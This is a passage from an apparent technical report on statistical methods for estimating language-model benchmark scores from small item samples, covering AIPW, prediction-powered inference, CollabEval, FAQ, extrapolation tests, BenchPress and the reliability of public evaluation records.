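where Σ adds up all *N* items, *r* is 1 for an item that was run and 0 otherwise, and *π* is the item's chance of being run (its "propensity"). Dividing by *π* makes each item that was run stand in for similar items that weren't. If every item has the same chance, *n*/*N*, this reduces to the corrected average above.

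In a medical study, researchers usually have to estimate the chance that a patient's measurement is missing, and their estimates could be wrong. AIPW still gives the right answer in large samples if either the estimated chances or the predictions are right. The developer draws the items herself and knows each item's chance of being drawn, so AIPW gives her the right answer in large samples however wrong her predictions are.

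The second route is *prediction-powered inference*, which combines a small set of real measurements with a machine-learning system's predictions of the rest. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proves that the resulting confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about that system, and that better predictions make the intervals narrower. Its examples come from fields such as astronomy and genomics. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method is a special case of the older missing-data estimator in which every item has the same chance of being selected. For a simple average, prediction-powered inference also closely resembles what survey statisticians call the difference estimator.

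Zhang and colleagues applied AIPW to benchmark prediction. For each target model, they fit a regression only on the items that the target has run, predicting its result on an item from the source models' results on that item. With 50 items, this reduced the average error from 4.8 to 3.3 points when targets resembled the source models.

An unbiased method isn't always the most accurate. In the same test, a regression that predicts the target's whole score from its 50 results, with no correction, had an error of only 2.9 points. A developer testing a small variation on a familiar model might reasonably accept some bias to reduce random error.

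### CollabEval

That version of AIPW fits its regression on the same 50 items it later uses to measure the regression's errors. Song and colleagues call this *double-dipping*. In the extreme case, a predictor could memorise the 50 results, so the gap on those items would be zero, AIPW would correct nothing, and the estimate would be as biased as the original filled-in one. In a test on house prices, Song and colleagues found that double-dipping made confidence intervals too narrow, so the intervals contained the true value less often than they should.

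CollabEval, which researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research published in July 2026, avoids this by never using an item's result to predict itself. It fills in a table of models and items as follows:

1. Take the items that at least one target model has run and divide them at random into ten groups.
2. Hide the target models' results on the first group, and fill in the whole table from everything else. Do the same for each of the other groups, which gives ten completed tables.
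3. For an item that a target has run, take the prediction from the table in which that result was hidden. For an item that it hasn't run, average the predictions from all ten tables.
4. Calculate the best *λ* and apply the correction.

The program first fills each model's empty cells with that model's average. It then approximates the whole table with one hidden factor, replaces the filled-in values with the approximation, and repeats both steps with two, four, eight and sixteen factors.

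More factors are useful here than for whole benchmarks, where two were enough. When the target model had run half the items, predictions from one factor narrowed the confidence intervals by 7.6% on average, and sixteen factors narrowed them by 12.5%. On MMLU, an IRT model with a single ability narrowed them by only 1.7%, compared with 10.6% for the default method.

The confidence interval is calculated with the variance formula, using variances and a correlation estimated from the data. A 90% interval extends 1.64 standard errors on each side of the estimate. In the worked case, it would be about 18 points wide, compared with 23 for the plain average.

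Fisch and colleagues tested CollabEval on five datasets. The last column shows how much narrower its intervals for a single model were than those from the plain average when the target had run half the items.

| Dataset | What it tests | Source models | Interval narrower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Following instructions, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo | 204 | 11.5% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions | 102 | 10.6% |
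| Attributed Question Answering | Giving answers that the cited evidence supports | 19 | 17.3% |
| WMT24++ | Translation from English into 55 languages | 13 | 12.9% |
| SWE-bench | Fixing software bugs | 10 or 11 | 10.5% |

The gains are larger when the target has run fewer items. When it had run 10 to 20% of them, the intervals were over 20% narrower on average, and over 30% narrower on Attributed Question Answering. Random sampling alone would need about 56% more items to narrow an interval by 20%. By the variance formula, a 20% narrowing implies a correlation of a little over 0.6, close to the one in the worked case.

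On average, CollabEval needed about 45% of the items to match the precision that the plain average reached with 60%. On a benchmark of 14,000 questions, that would mean running 6,300 instead of 8,400. The saving is useful, but much smaller than if 100 questions could replace all 14,000.

The 90% intervals also contained the full-benchmark score close to 90% of the time when Fisch and colleagues repeated each experiment 10,000 times on resampled items. This share, called *coverage*, stayed between 88% and 92% on every dataset when they ran half the items, however many groups they used.

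The choice of source models affected the width of the intervals but not their coverage. Randomly chosen source models gave slightly narrower intervals than the highest-scoring ones. The lowest-scoring ones gave the widest intervals, though these were still narrower than the plain average's.

### Comparing two new models

A developer often wants to know which of two versions of her model is better, rather than the exact score of either. Suppose both are right about 60% of the time, and she runs each on its own random set of 50 items. Each score has a standard error of 6.9 points. The standard error of the difference is √2 × 6.9, or 9.8 points, because both scores have sampling error.

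If she runs both versions on the same 50 items, an unusually hard sample lowers both scores, and most of that effect cancels out of the difference. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two versions' results, the standard error falls to 6.9 points. This *paired* sampling requires no extra runs.

CollabEval with paired sampling, which tests both targets on the same items, gave the narrowest intervals for comparing two targets. They were over 30% narrower on average than those from plain averages on separate samples. Some of that gain comes from the pairing alone, since plain averages also did better when the targets shared items. Sharing items made almost no difference to estimates of a single model's score. Comparisons with a source model are paired automatically, because the source model already has results on nearly every item.

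Sharing items gives the matrix completion less varied results to learn from, so its predictions depend more on the source models' results. Separate samples may therefore be better when there are few source models and the developer only wants each version's score.

### Choosing items with unequal chances

The correction requires randomly drawn questions, but some questions can be more likely to be drawn than others, as long as the developer knows each one's probability. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses this to combine the correction with the adaptive testing described in the previous part. Its method, Factorized Active Querying (FAQ), learns hidden factors for the questions from past models' results. It then draws one question at a time for the new model and updates its predictions after each answer.

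FAQ is most likely to draw questions that the new model has about a 50% chance of getting right, since their results are the hardest to predict. Early on, it also favours questions that would reveal the most about the model's hidden factors. To correct for this uneven selection, it weights each gap between result and prediction by the inverse of the question's chance of being drawn. If a question is twice as likely to be drawn as under equal selection, its gap counts half as much. By default, every question keeps at least a twentieth of the chance it would have under equal selection, so no gap can count more than 20 times as much as usual.

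Wu and colleagues tested FAQ on about 4,400 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They used the older half as source models and the newer half as targets, and ran between 2.5% and 25% of the questions. With complete records for the older models, FAQ's intervals were as narrow as those from random sampling with four to five times as many questions, or from the best competing method with about twice as many. Coverage stayed close to the intended 95% and did not drift for newer or more accurate models.

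These gains are much larger than CollabEval's. The adaptive choice of questions probably explains some of the difference. The records probably matter too, because they contain about 26 million results from 2,200 older models on the 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro, and many of those models are closely related. A developer with records from 20 unrelated models should expect smaller gains.

FAQ still beat the alternatives when Wu and colleagues removed more than half of the old results, but its advantage was small when only 0.1% of them remained. In another test, FAQ had no past results for the benchmark GPQA, so it used factors from similarly worded MMLU-Pro questions. It then did at best as well as random sampling with 1.32 times as many questions. Wu and colleagues say that FAQ can't be expected to beat random sampling without any history or other useful information.

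### Relying on the fitted model instead

Some methods use few real results without applying this correction, so the accuracy of their intervals depends on the fitted model. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026) deals with a related problem, where human ratings are expensive. The target models answer every prompt, several AI graders score the answers, and people rate only a few of them. The method arranges the scores in a three-way table of models, prompts and raters, and assumes that a few hidden factors explain the scores. It learns the factors for models and prompts from the AI graders, then uses the human ratings only to learn how people weigh those factors.

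With few human ratings, this approach can estimate how people would judge a model on a single prompt or a narrow group of prompts, which a corrected average can't do. On BigGen Bench, a set of varied writing and reasoning tasks, the approach could tell models apart within a category with fewer than one human rating for every two prompts.

But the basic intervals treat the learned factors as exact. In simulations with 500 prompts and 500 human ratings, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 85 to 92% of the time. More human ratings made the problem worse, because the intervals narrowed around a slightly wrong value. Computing the intervals by refitting the whole model many times on simulated data raised coverage to 93 to 99% and made the intervals about 20% wider. All of these simulations drew their data from the assumed low-rank model, so they don't test the intervals when that assumption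 is wrong.

### Where the correction stops helping

The guarantees for CollabEval and FAQ are *asymptotic*, meaning that they become exact only as the number of items grows. With few items, the estimates of *λ* and of the variance are noisy, so weak predictions can make the result worse. Song and colleagues cite a result by Mani and colleagues that, for normally distributed data, the tuned correction beats the plain average only if the correlation is greater than 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.14 with 50 items and 0.35 with ten.

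Choosing items at random is essential, but it is easy to get wrong by accident. Suppose the predictions are accurate on easy items but 10 points too high on hard ones, and each kind makes up half the benchmark. If the developer runs only the quickest items, which are mostly easy, she will find almost no gap between the predicted and actual scores. She will therefore correct almost nothing, and her estimate will be about 5 points too high. The same could happen if she draws items at random but drops those on which her model ran out of time. The plain average would be biased too, because those items are missing for a reason related to the result.

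The gain also shrinks as she runs more of the benchmark, because fewer unseen items are left to learn from. With 500 of the 1,000 items and a correlation of 0.6, the variance falls by 18% instead of a third, and the standard error drops only from 2.2 to 2.0 points. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, where the targets resembled the source models, AIPW reduced the average error with 200 items from 2.1 to 1.8 points.

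(These formulas treat the benchmark as a sample from a larger pool of possible questions, as Fisch and colleagues do. Wu and colleagues instead estimate the score on the fixed set of questions, which is what a release table reports. For that score, the standard errors in the 50-item case are slightly smaller, about 6.8 and 5.4 points, and both fall to zero once the developer has run everything.)

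Finally, an unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. If a new model succeeds and fails on different items from the source models, the predictions will correlate weakly with its results, and estimating its score will take almost as many items as plain random sampling. This may well be true of frontier models, since Zhang and colleagues found that AIPW helped much less when the target was stronger than all the source models.

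## Do the predictions hold for new and stronger models?

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from tests of *interpolation*, in which the target model resembles the source models. A researcher hides some results at random from a large table and predicts them, so nearly every target has some sources of similar strength. Predicting the results of a new model that scores higher than every model on record is *extrapolation*. Developers face this problem all the time because they build new models to beat the old ones. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), new benchmarks "get created and solved with clockwork regularity".

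### Eleven methods in two tests

Zhang and colleagues compared interpolation and extrapolation directly, in work they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Their 19 benchmarks are six tasks from the HELM leaderboard, five older language tests from a collection called GLUE, seven tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and ImageNet, which tests image recognition. They had between 83 and 448 models for each. (In the main text they give the minimum as 84, but their appendix lists 83 for the HELM tasks.)

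Five of the 11 methods already existed: the random-sample baseline, two versions of anchor points, and the two tinyBenchmarks estimators, P-IRT and GP-IRT. The researchers added six more, including AIPW, the corrected average from the previous part. The simplest addition works like this:

1. Pick 50 items at random.
2. Take the source models' results on those items and their full scores, and fit a regression that predicts the full score from the 50 results.
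3. Run the target on the same 50 items and put its results into the regression.

The regression has 50 weights, one per item, and is often fit to not many more than 50 source models. Zhang and colleagues therefore used *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty on large weights, much like the penalty in BenchPress.

For the interpolation test, they drew three quarters of the models at random as sources and predicted the scores of the rest. For the extrapolation test, they ranked the models by their true scores, used the weakest half as sources and the top 30% as targets, and left out the 20% in between. They repeated each test 100 times. The table gives the average error in points over all 19 benchmarks.

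| Method | Interpolation, 50 items | Extrapolation, 50 items | Extrapolation, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random items with ridge regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets with ridge regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Items and weights optimised together | 3.0 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Lasso (regression that keeps only a few items) | 3.6 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
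| Matrix completion on items | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Anchor points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Anchor points with regression | 3.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| P-IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| GP-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

In the interpolation test, nearly every method beat the random sample, and ridge regression on random items beat most of the methods that choose their items carefully. Searching 10,000 sets of items for the best one reduced the error by only another 0.2 points. Complicated methods also took longer to fit. GP-IRT needed about 29 minutes on ImageNet, while the simple regression took 0.02 seconds.

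In the extrapolation test, the same regression had three times the error of the random sample. Running 200 items instead of 50 hardly reduced the regression's error but more than halved the random sample's. With 50 items, only AIPW had a smaller error than the random sample, and it did better on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. The gain was small, however. AIPW reduced the average error from 4.6 to 4.0 points, about as much as 16 more random items would, and with 200 items the two methods did equally well. Eleven of the 19 benchmarks have 1,000 items or fewer, so 200 items are at least a fifth of each.

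Zhang and colleagues' averages only partly support their further claim that the random sample beats every other method, even in interpolation, if it gets twice as many items. With 100 items, the random sample's interpolation error was 3.3 points, but three of the regression methods had errors between 2.7 and 3.0 with only 50. The claim fits better at larger sizes, where the random sample with 200 items was about level with the best methods at 100. The claim is clearly true for extrapolation, where the random sample's error was 3.1 points with 100 items and no method did better than 4.0 with 50.

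### Why the regression fails

The regression fits a rule to the source models, and the rule is only accurate within their range. A simplified version uses just the target's average on the 50 items. Suppose the sources' full scores average 40%, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the random choice of items adds a standard error of 6.9 points to each model's 50-item average. The sources' 50-item averages then vary partly because of skill, with a variance of 8², or 64, and partly because of luck, with a variance of 6.9², or about 48. If a model's 50-item average differs from 40%, the regression therefore predicts a full score that differs from 40% by 64/112, or 57%, as much.

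This rule works well for a target whose true score is 45%. The prediction is about 2 points too low on average, but its random error falls from 6.9 points to 3.9. For a target at 60%, a little above the best sources, the average prediction is 51%. For a target at 80%, it is 63%, which is 17 points too low. This error can't be detected from the source models' results, because none of them scored that high.

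The rule also understates progress. If a new version of the developer's model is really 10 points better than the last one, the predictions will show a gain of about 6 points.

The full regression gives each item its own weight, which causes another problem. If every source model got an item wrong, the item doesn't distinguish them, so ridge regression gives it a weight of exactly zero. A stronger model may get many such items right, but its predicted score won't change. This probably explains some of the large error that remained with 200 items, since most of the shortfall would have disappeared in the simplified version.

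Methods that rely less on a rule learned from the source models lost less accuracy. The random sample uses no source models. AIPW corrects its predictions, so weak sources make it less precise but don't bias it. The IRT estimators can give the target a higher ability than any source model, but hardly any source model got the hardest items right, so the difficulties of those items are poorly known.

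The extrapolation test is harder than predicting the scores of most real releases. A developer would keep the better half of her records, and her model will usually be only a few points ahead of the previous best, whereas the test leaves a gap of a fifth of all the models between the sources and the targets. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues ran a less extreme test, using only models with less than 80% accuracy as sources. The regression still beat the random sample for targets below 80% but became much worse for targets above it. AIPW's advantage also shrank as the targets moved further beyond the sources.

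### Measuring how similar two models are

Strength is only one way in which a target can differ from its sources, so Zhang and colleagues also measured similarity item by item. They counted the share of items on which two models agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. Two models that each score 60% would agree on 52% of items by chance alone (0.6² + 0.4²). The similarity is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that agreement could exceed chance:

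(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agree on 71% of items, their similarity is 0.19/0.48, or about 0.4. A value of 1 means they succeed and fail on exactly the same items, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. The target's overall similarity is the average of its similarities to all the source models.

A target much stronger than the source almost automatically has a low similarity to it. Suppose the source scores 40%, and the target scores 90% and gets right everything the source gets right. The two models agree on half the items, but chance alone would give 42%, so the similarity is only 0.14. Because the measure combines the gap in strength with differences in the pattern of mistakes, we can't use it to tell which of them makes a target hard to predict.

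Scores near 0 or 100% are easier to estimate by any method, so the researchers divided each error by √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the target's true score, before relating error to similarity. Less similar targets then had larger errors for nearly every method except the random sample, whose error depended little on similarity. With ridge regression on random items, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. A correlation of −0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in error, but the direction is consistent.

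AIPW showed the same pattern. On ImageNet, its average error with 50 items was smaller than the random sample's with 100, but the random sample did better for the least similar targets. A developer who doesn't know how unusual her model is can't tell which case applies. She can estimate its similarity from the items she has run, but with 50 items the estimate will be noisy.

The theory behind newer methods has the same limit. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) extends the cached-response method described earlier by comparing models' answers to similar questions, not only identical ones. This lets it also predict a benchmark that the target has never run. The table shows the average error in points when models had run about half the benchmarks, and half of the questions in each.

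| Collection | Models on record | Low-rank matrix completion | Cached responses to similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM tasks | 10 | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| HELM tasks | 93 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| *Every Eval Ever* tasks | 10 | 10.9 | 8.1 |
| *Every Eval Ever* tasks | 45 | 9.6 | 7.0 |

Helm and colleagues prove that, given enough source models, this version does at least as well as the earlier one. But the proof assumes that the target and source models are drawn at random from the same population. A model stronger than every source doesn't meet that assumption, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

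### BenchPress on newly released models

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress, which predicts scores for whole benchmarks, on 27 models released between January 2025 (DeepSeek-R1) and November 2025 (GPT-5.1). For each one, they fitted BenchPress only on models released earlier, gave it one, five or ten of the new model's scores, chosen at random, and had it predict the rest. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

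Counting revealed scores as zero errors lowers the median error a great deal when the model has few known scores. Grok 3 Beta has 21 known scores, so with ten revealed, its errors include ten zeros and eleven real errors, and the median is the smallest real error, 0.5 points. The table shows how the result depends on the number of known scores.

| Target model | Known scores | Error, 1 revealed | Error, 5 revealed | Error, 10 revealed |
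|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23 | 10.6 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 37 | 9.9 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Median of all 27 | 34 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.6 |

The three models with more than 60 known scores give the fairest estimate, because only a small share of their errors are zeros. They suggest a median error of about 5 to 7 points with five scores and 4 to 6 with ten. The first few scores still help a lot, but the second five help much less than the headline figures imply.

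The researchers also dropped any hidden score that BenchPress couldn't predict. These probably include scores on benchmarks that no earlier model had been tested on, since BenchPress needs some past scores to estimate a benchmark's average and spread. New benchmarks often appear along with new models, so a developer would meet more of these cases than the test includes.

The result is also limited because the test window leaves out GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest models in the matrix. Zeng and Papailiopoulos ended the window at GPT-5.1 because BenchPress could have learned from almost the whole matrix when predicting any later model's scores. They set the window before looking at any errors, so they did not pick models whose scores BenchPress happened to predict well.

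New models are also not necessarily stronger than earlier ones. The 27 targets include small, cheap models such as GPT-5 nano, whose scores are well inside the range of earlier results. With one revealed score, the error was 4.3 points for GPT-5 nano and 14.0 for GPT-5, which was released at about the same time. With five scores, the errors were 2.9 and 4.7, respectively. One score may not be enough to tell how far ahead a strong model is, but a handful usually is.

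DeepSeek-R1 may be the best example of a new kind of model, because OpenAI's o1 was almost the only reasoning model on record when R1 came out. With five of R1's scores revealed, the prediction error was 7.2 points, the second highest of the 27 models. R1 also had the fewest source models, 23, so we can't tell from this result whether it was hard to predict because it was a new kind of model or because it had so few source models.

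### What makes a model easy to predict?

BenchPress's error is about forty times larger for the hardest model to predict than for the easiest, among the 84 models in the matrix. To find out why, Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested whether nine properties of models and seven of benchmarks were related to the error. For some properties, they checked whether models with more of the property had larger or smaller errors. For others, they removed part of the data and predicted the same scores again. They counted a property as relevant only if the chance of seeing such a result without a real effect was below 1% on two error measures.

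Five properties of models passed. Errors were smaller for:

- reasoning models
- models with high scores
- models with many known scores
- models with at least one close peer, meaning another model whose scores have a correlation of 0.95 or more with the target's
- models released soon after the ones that BenchPress learned from

To test the last of these, they sorted the 84 models by release date and split them into thirds. They then predicted the newest third's scores from three revealed scores per model, using either the oldest third or the middle third as sources. The middle third gave better predictions. A developer should therefore keep her records up to date, since older models predict a new model's scores less well.

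The result for close peers agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding on similarity. Predictions for a target model became worse when the researchers removed its close peers from the matrix. They conclude that BenchPress can't reliably predict a model's scores when no other model on record has a similar pattern.

High-scoring models were easier to predict in the hide-half test, which kept all the other models as sources. The sources for GPT-5.5 included Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so even predictions for the strongest models were interpolation. The finding therefore does not contradict the extrapolation test.

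Removing all the models from the target's own company had no clear effect on prediction error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that predictions depend on models having similar patterns of scores, not on their having the same maker. The evidence that a shared maker doesn't matter is thin, because on one of the two error measures, the chance of seeing such a result without a real effect was 1.1%, just above their cutoff for statistical significance. Model size had no detectable effect either, but only 25 models have a published size.

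Three benchmark properties passed too: many known scores, a narrow range of scores, and another benchmark that tracks the scores closely.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

Taken alone, Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that prediction fails for new models, while the BenchPress test suggests that five scores are enough. Their numbers are hard to compare because the studies differ in several ways.

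The extrapolation test and BenchPress have different baselines. In the extrapolation test, the target had already answered a random sample of 50 items from the benchmark being predicted. Its score on those items was a good estimate, so a method had to beat an error of 4.6 points to be worth using. BenchPress had none of the target's results on the benchmark it was predicting, so its natural baseline is guessing the benchmark's average, which missed by a median of 10 points in the hide-half test. An error of 5 points would therefore be too large to be useful in the extrapolation test but good for BenchPress.

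They also measure errors differently, with a mean in the extrapolation test and a median that includes zeros in the BenchPress test.

The two tests differ most in their source models. The extrapolation test removed every model close in strength to the targets, whereas the BenchPress test removed only models released after the target. For example, when BenchPress predicted GPT-5.1, its 59 sources included GPT-5, released three months earlier. Most new models have a similar predecessor, so the BenchPress test is closer to ordinary use. The extrapolation test is a better guide for a model that is far ahead of all earlier ones.

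The methods also handle strong models differently. Ridge regression pulls every prediction towards the sources' average. BenchPress starts from the target's own average on a standardised scale and doesn't pull it back, so a model 2 standard deviations above average on its probes starts with a prediction 2 above average on every other benchmark. This avoids the regression's worst failure, but the spread of past scores may be a poor guide to future ones. For example, if earlier models averaged about 5% on a very hard benchmark, with a standard deviation of 0.7 on the logit scale, a model 2 standard deviations above average would get a prediction of about 17%. If a new training method had raised its real score to 50%, the prediction would be 33 points too low.

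Zeng and Papailiopoulos recommend the component method by Ruan and co-authors, rather than their own, for predicting a stronger model's scores when the matrix contains only weaker models.

### Forecasts from release dates and ratings

Another approach is to predict new models' scores without testing the models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods for this. The methods use either a model's release date or the amount of computation used to train it, and predict a benchmark score directly or through an intermediate measure of general ability.

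They tried two intermediate measures, the general factor in a model's scores on other benchmarks and its *Elo rating* on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. As in chess, a model gains points by winning. Ratings are public for most leading models, including closed ones, and they don't hit a ceiling as benchmark scores do. But they only have meaning relative to the other models on the site at the time.

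The forecast through Elo has two steps:

1. Fit a straight line that predicts Elo from the release date, using only models that were the best of their time.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the benchmark score from Elo, using all the models.

Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They divided the models into four groups by release date, then fitted each method on the oldest group to predict the second, on the two oldest to predict the third, and so on. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error, in points, when they predicted a benchmark score from one known fact about each later model.

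| Known fact about the model | Error (points) |
|---|---|
| General factor from other benchmarks | 6.8 |
| Elo rating | 8.0 |
| Training computation | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

The first row is close to the developer's situation, since she can work out a general factor from the benchmarks she has run. It suggests that a single general factor learned from older models remains useful for newer ones. But all six benchmarks come from the same leaderboard and developers knew them well, so this is a fairly easy test.

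Full forecasts use only the date or the amount of computation as input. For the best models of each period, predicting benchmark scores directly from the date gave an error of 12.5 points. Predicting the general factor or Elo from the date first, and then the scores from that, gave errors of 8.2 and 9.5 points respectively. These figures come from few models, and the researchers warn that they are noisy.

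Such a forecast estimates what the best models of a given month will score, which is useful for planning. But two models released on the same day would get the same forecast, so the developer can't use it to learn whether her own model is one of the best.

The same work also shows how much an agent benchmark's score depends on the *scaffold*, the software around a model that lets it use tools and take many steps. Pimpale and colleagues used a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python program runner, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. With it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.2% for the best public scaffold known to use the same model. They forecast scores for January 2026 of 54% with the simple scaffold and 87% with the best ones.

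The two forecasts differ by 33 points, far more than the error of any of the better prediction methods. In a score matrix that combines results from different scaffolds, this difference will look like a difference between models. If the developer uses such a matrix to predict her model's agent scores, she also has to determine which scaffold the prediction applies to.

### Models trained towards one benchmark

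Every method here assumes that a model's scores are related to each other in the same way as past models' scores. A developer can break that relation by training a model for a particular test. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 argues that developers will eventually find the simplest way to raise a benchmark's score, which often isn't to improve the ability its makers meant to measure. For example, a model that scores 90% on a coding benchmark may succeed on far fewer than 90% of real coding tasks.

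If a model has been specially trained for one of the probes, all its predicted scores will be too high. In the worked example for BenchPress, the developer's model had an average standardised score of 0.8 on five probes and a predicted score of 79% on a coding benchmark. If special training had raised one probe score by 2 standard deviations, the average would have risen to 1.2. Even with no change in the hidden numbers, the coding prediction would have risen to about 85%. The predictions for the other missing benchmarks would also have risen, each by an amount that depends on that benchmark's average and spread. The developer can reduce this risk by using more probes or by choosing ones she hasn't trained for.

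If she has trained the model for a benchmark that isn't a probe, the prediction will underestimate the score she would publish. But it may be a better guide than that score to how the model does on similar tasks it wasn't trained for. The difference between the predicted and actual scores is useful, and she can only measure it by running the benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos list similar reasons to keep running benchmarks that BenchPress predicts well, including that a real run can show where a model fails and whether it may have seen the test questions before.

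Within a single benchmark, the danger from memorised answers is greatest when everyone uses the same short list of items. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 100 published items that stand in for a 14,000-item benchmark. It will get them all right, so an IRT method will estimate an extremely high ability and predict a score near 100%. A fresh random sample of 100 items would probably include only about one of the memorised items, which would change the average by at most one point.

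## What records exist, and how far can they be trusted?

All of these methods learn from other people's results, so mistakes in those results can cause wrong predictions for a new model. The developer can easily find aggregate scores for almost any well-known model. Item-level records are scarcer, and two of the largest public collections of them have stopped growing. The five collections below all include aggregate scores.

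| Collection | Item-level records | Models | Still growing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | Yes, with prompts and answers | Open and closed | No, since June 2026 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Yes | Open only | No, since March 2025 |
| Every Eval Ever | For some runs | Open and closed | Yes |
| BenchPress matrix | No | Open and closed | Yes |
| Epoch AI's capability index | No | Open and closed | Yes |

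### HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard

HELM, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, runs open and closed models through the same software, so its scores are easier to compare than scores copied from many sources. For example, the folder that Stanford (2024) published for a safety test of Cohere's Command R has separate files for the requests, the model's answers and the statistics for each item. According to HELM's *Downloading Raw Results*, anyone can download such files without an account. Most sub-projects take up a few hundred gigabytes, and the oldest takes up more than 5 terabytes.

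HELM's table is also unusually full. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos turned it into a matrix of 83 models and 207 benchmarks, 57% of the cells had a score, compared with 23% in their own matrix and 8% in one they built from Every Eval Ever.

According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the software since June 1, 2026, and the leaderboards will get no new evaluations. As HELM's records age, they will become less useful for predicting new models' scores, because older sources give less accurate predictions.

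Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, tested over 11,000 models for its Open LLM Leaderboard from 2023 onwards, according to its *OpenEvals* page. From June 2024 the leaderboard used six benchmarks: IFEval, MuSR, GPQA, MATH, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro. Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in March 2025, according to a post by burtenshaw on the company's site, but the results are still online.

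The item-level records take some work to use. Hugging Face publishes them as one dataset per model. The leaderboard gave every model the same six benchmarks, and most datasets have between 42,000 and 49,000 rows. But some have as few as 9,400 and others as many as 80,900, so a researcher has to check for incomplete or repeated runs. In *Understanding raw result data files*, jerome-white asked how to read the leaderboard's earlier files, and the leaderboard's team replied that they had changed the logging system several times and had no official way to download the files in bulk. Many of the models are also near-copies, such as a dozen versions of one developer's orca_mini.

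Newer public data consists mostly of aggregate scores. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a single file that combines scores from several benchmarks, including AIME 2026. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) has released its full leaderboard history, with ratings since May 2023. Epoch AI gives each model version one index value with a confidence range, and its table includes GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026. An index value can help estimate a model's general ability, but it doesn't provide the model's score on a particular benchmark.

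### Every Eval Ever

Batzner and colleagues started Every Eval Ever because testing programs and leaderboards save their results in incompatible formats. They counted 31 of them. Their database uses one *schema*, a fixed list of fields that describe a test run:

- who ran the test, and where the result comes from
- which model it was, and whether the tester used a company's API or local software
- the settings, such as *temperature*, which controls how random the model's choice of words is
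- the scores, and whether higher or lower is better

Converter programs translate the logs of three common testing tools (HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI) into this format, and volunteers have written more for individual leaderboards. The database accepts records with missing fields because a stricter rule would exclude many existing results. If two results for the same model and benchmark disagree, it keeps both. Nobody can overwrite an accepted record, so a correction is a new record that points to the old one.

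IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports the team's estimate that the database could save researchers up to $370,000 worth of repeated work. But about 71% of the runs come from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, so their scores were probably copied from papers. Item-level data is much rarer. To demonstrate item response theory, Batzner and colleagues used three datasets: GPQA Diamond (198 items and 69 models), JudgeBench (350 items and 55 models) and Wordle Arena (63 items and 46 models). These are much smaller than the dataset behind the tinyBenchmarks results on MMLU, which had 14,000 items and roughly 296 source models.

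The records often leave out details that a researcher would need to compare two scores. About 98% of the rows don't identify the service that ran the model. Most rows also omit the temperature, which appears in only 23% of them when every format is weighted equally.

The database also lists some models under more than one name. Its statistics count "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 runs, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604, as two models, and the same happens with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The true number of models is therefore probably below 22,235. If a researcher left such duplicates in a score matrix, each row would have only part of the model's scores. A test that hid some of one row's scores could also make a method look too accurate, because the method could copy the hidden scores from the duplicate row.

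### Building the BenchPress matrix

Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected their own scores so that they could control for such duplicates. They worked in four steps:

1. They started with a few prominent recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They collected the scores in each model's release post, technical report, Hugging Face page and *system card*, a document in which a company describes a model's abilities and risks.
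2. These documents usually include rivals' scores as well. Whenever a new model turned up, they searched its documents too, until they found no more models.
3. They filled some of the gaps from six sets of leaderboards, including those of Epoch AI and Arena.
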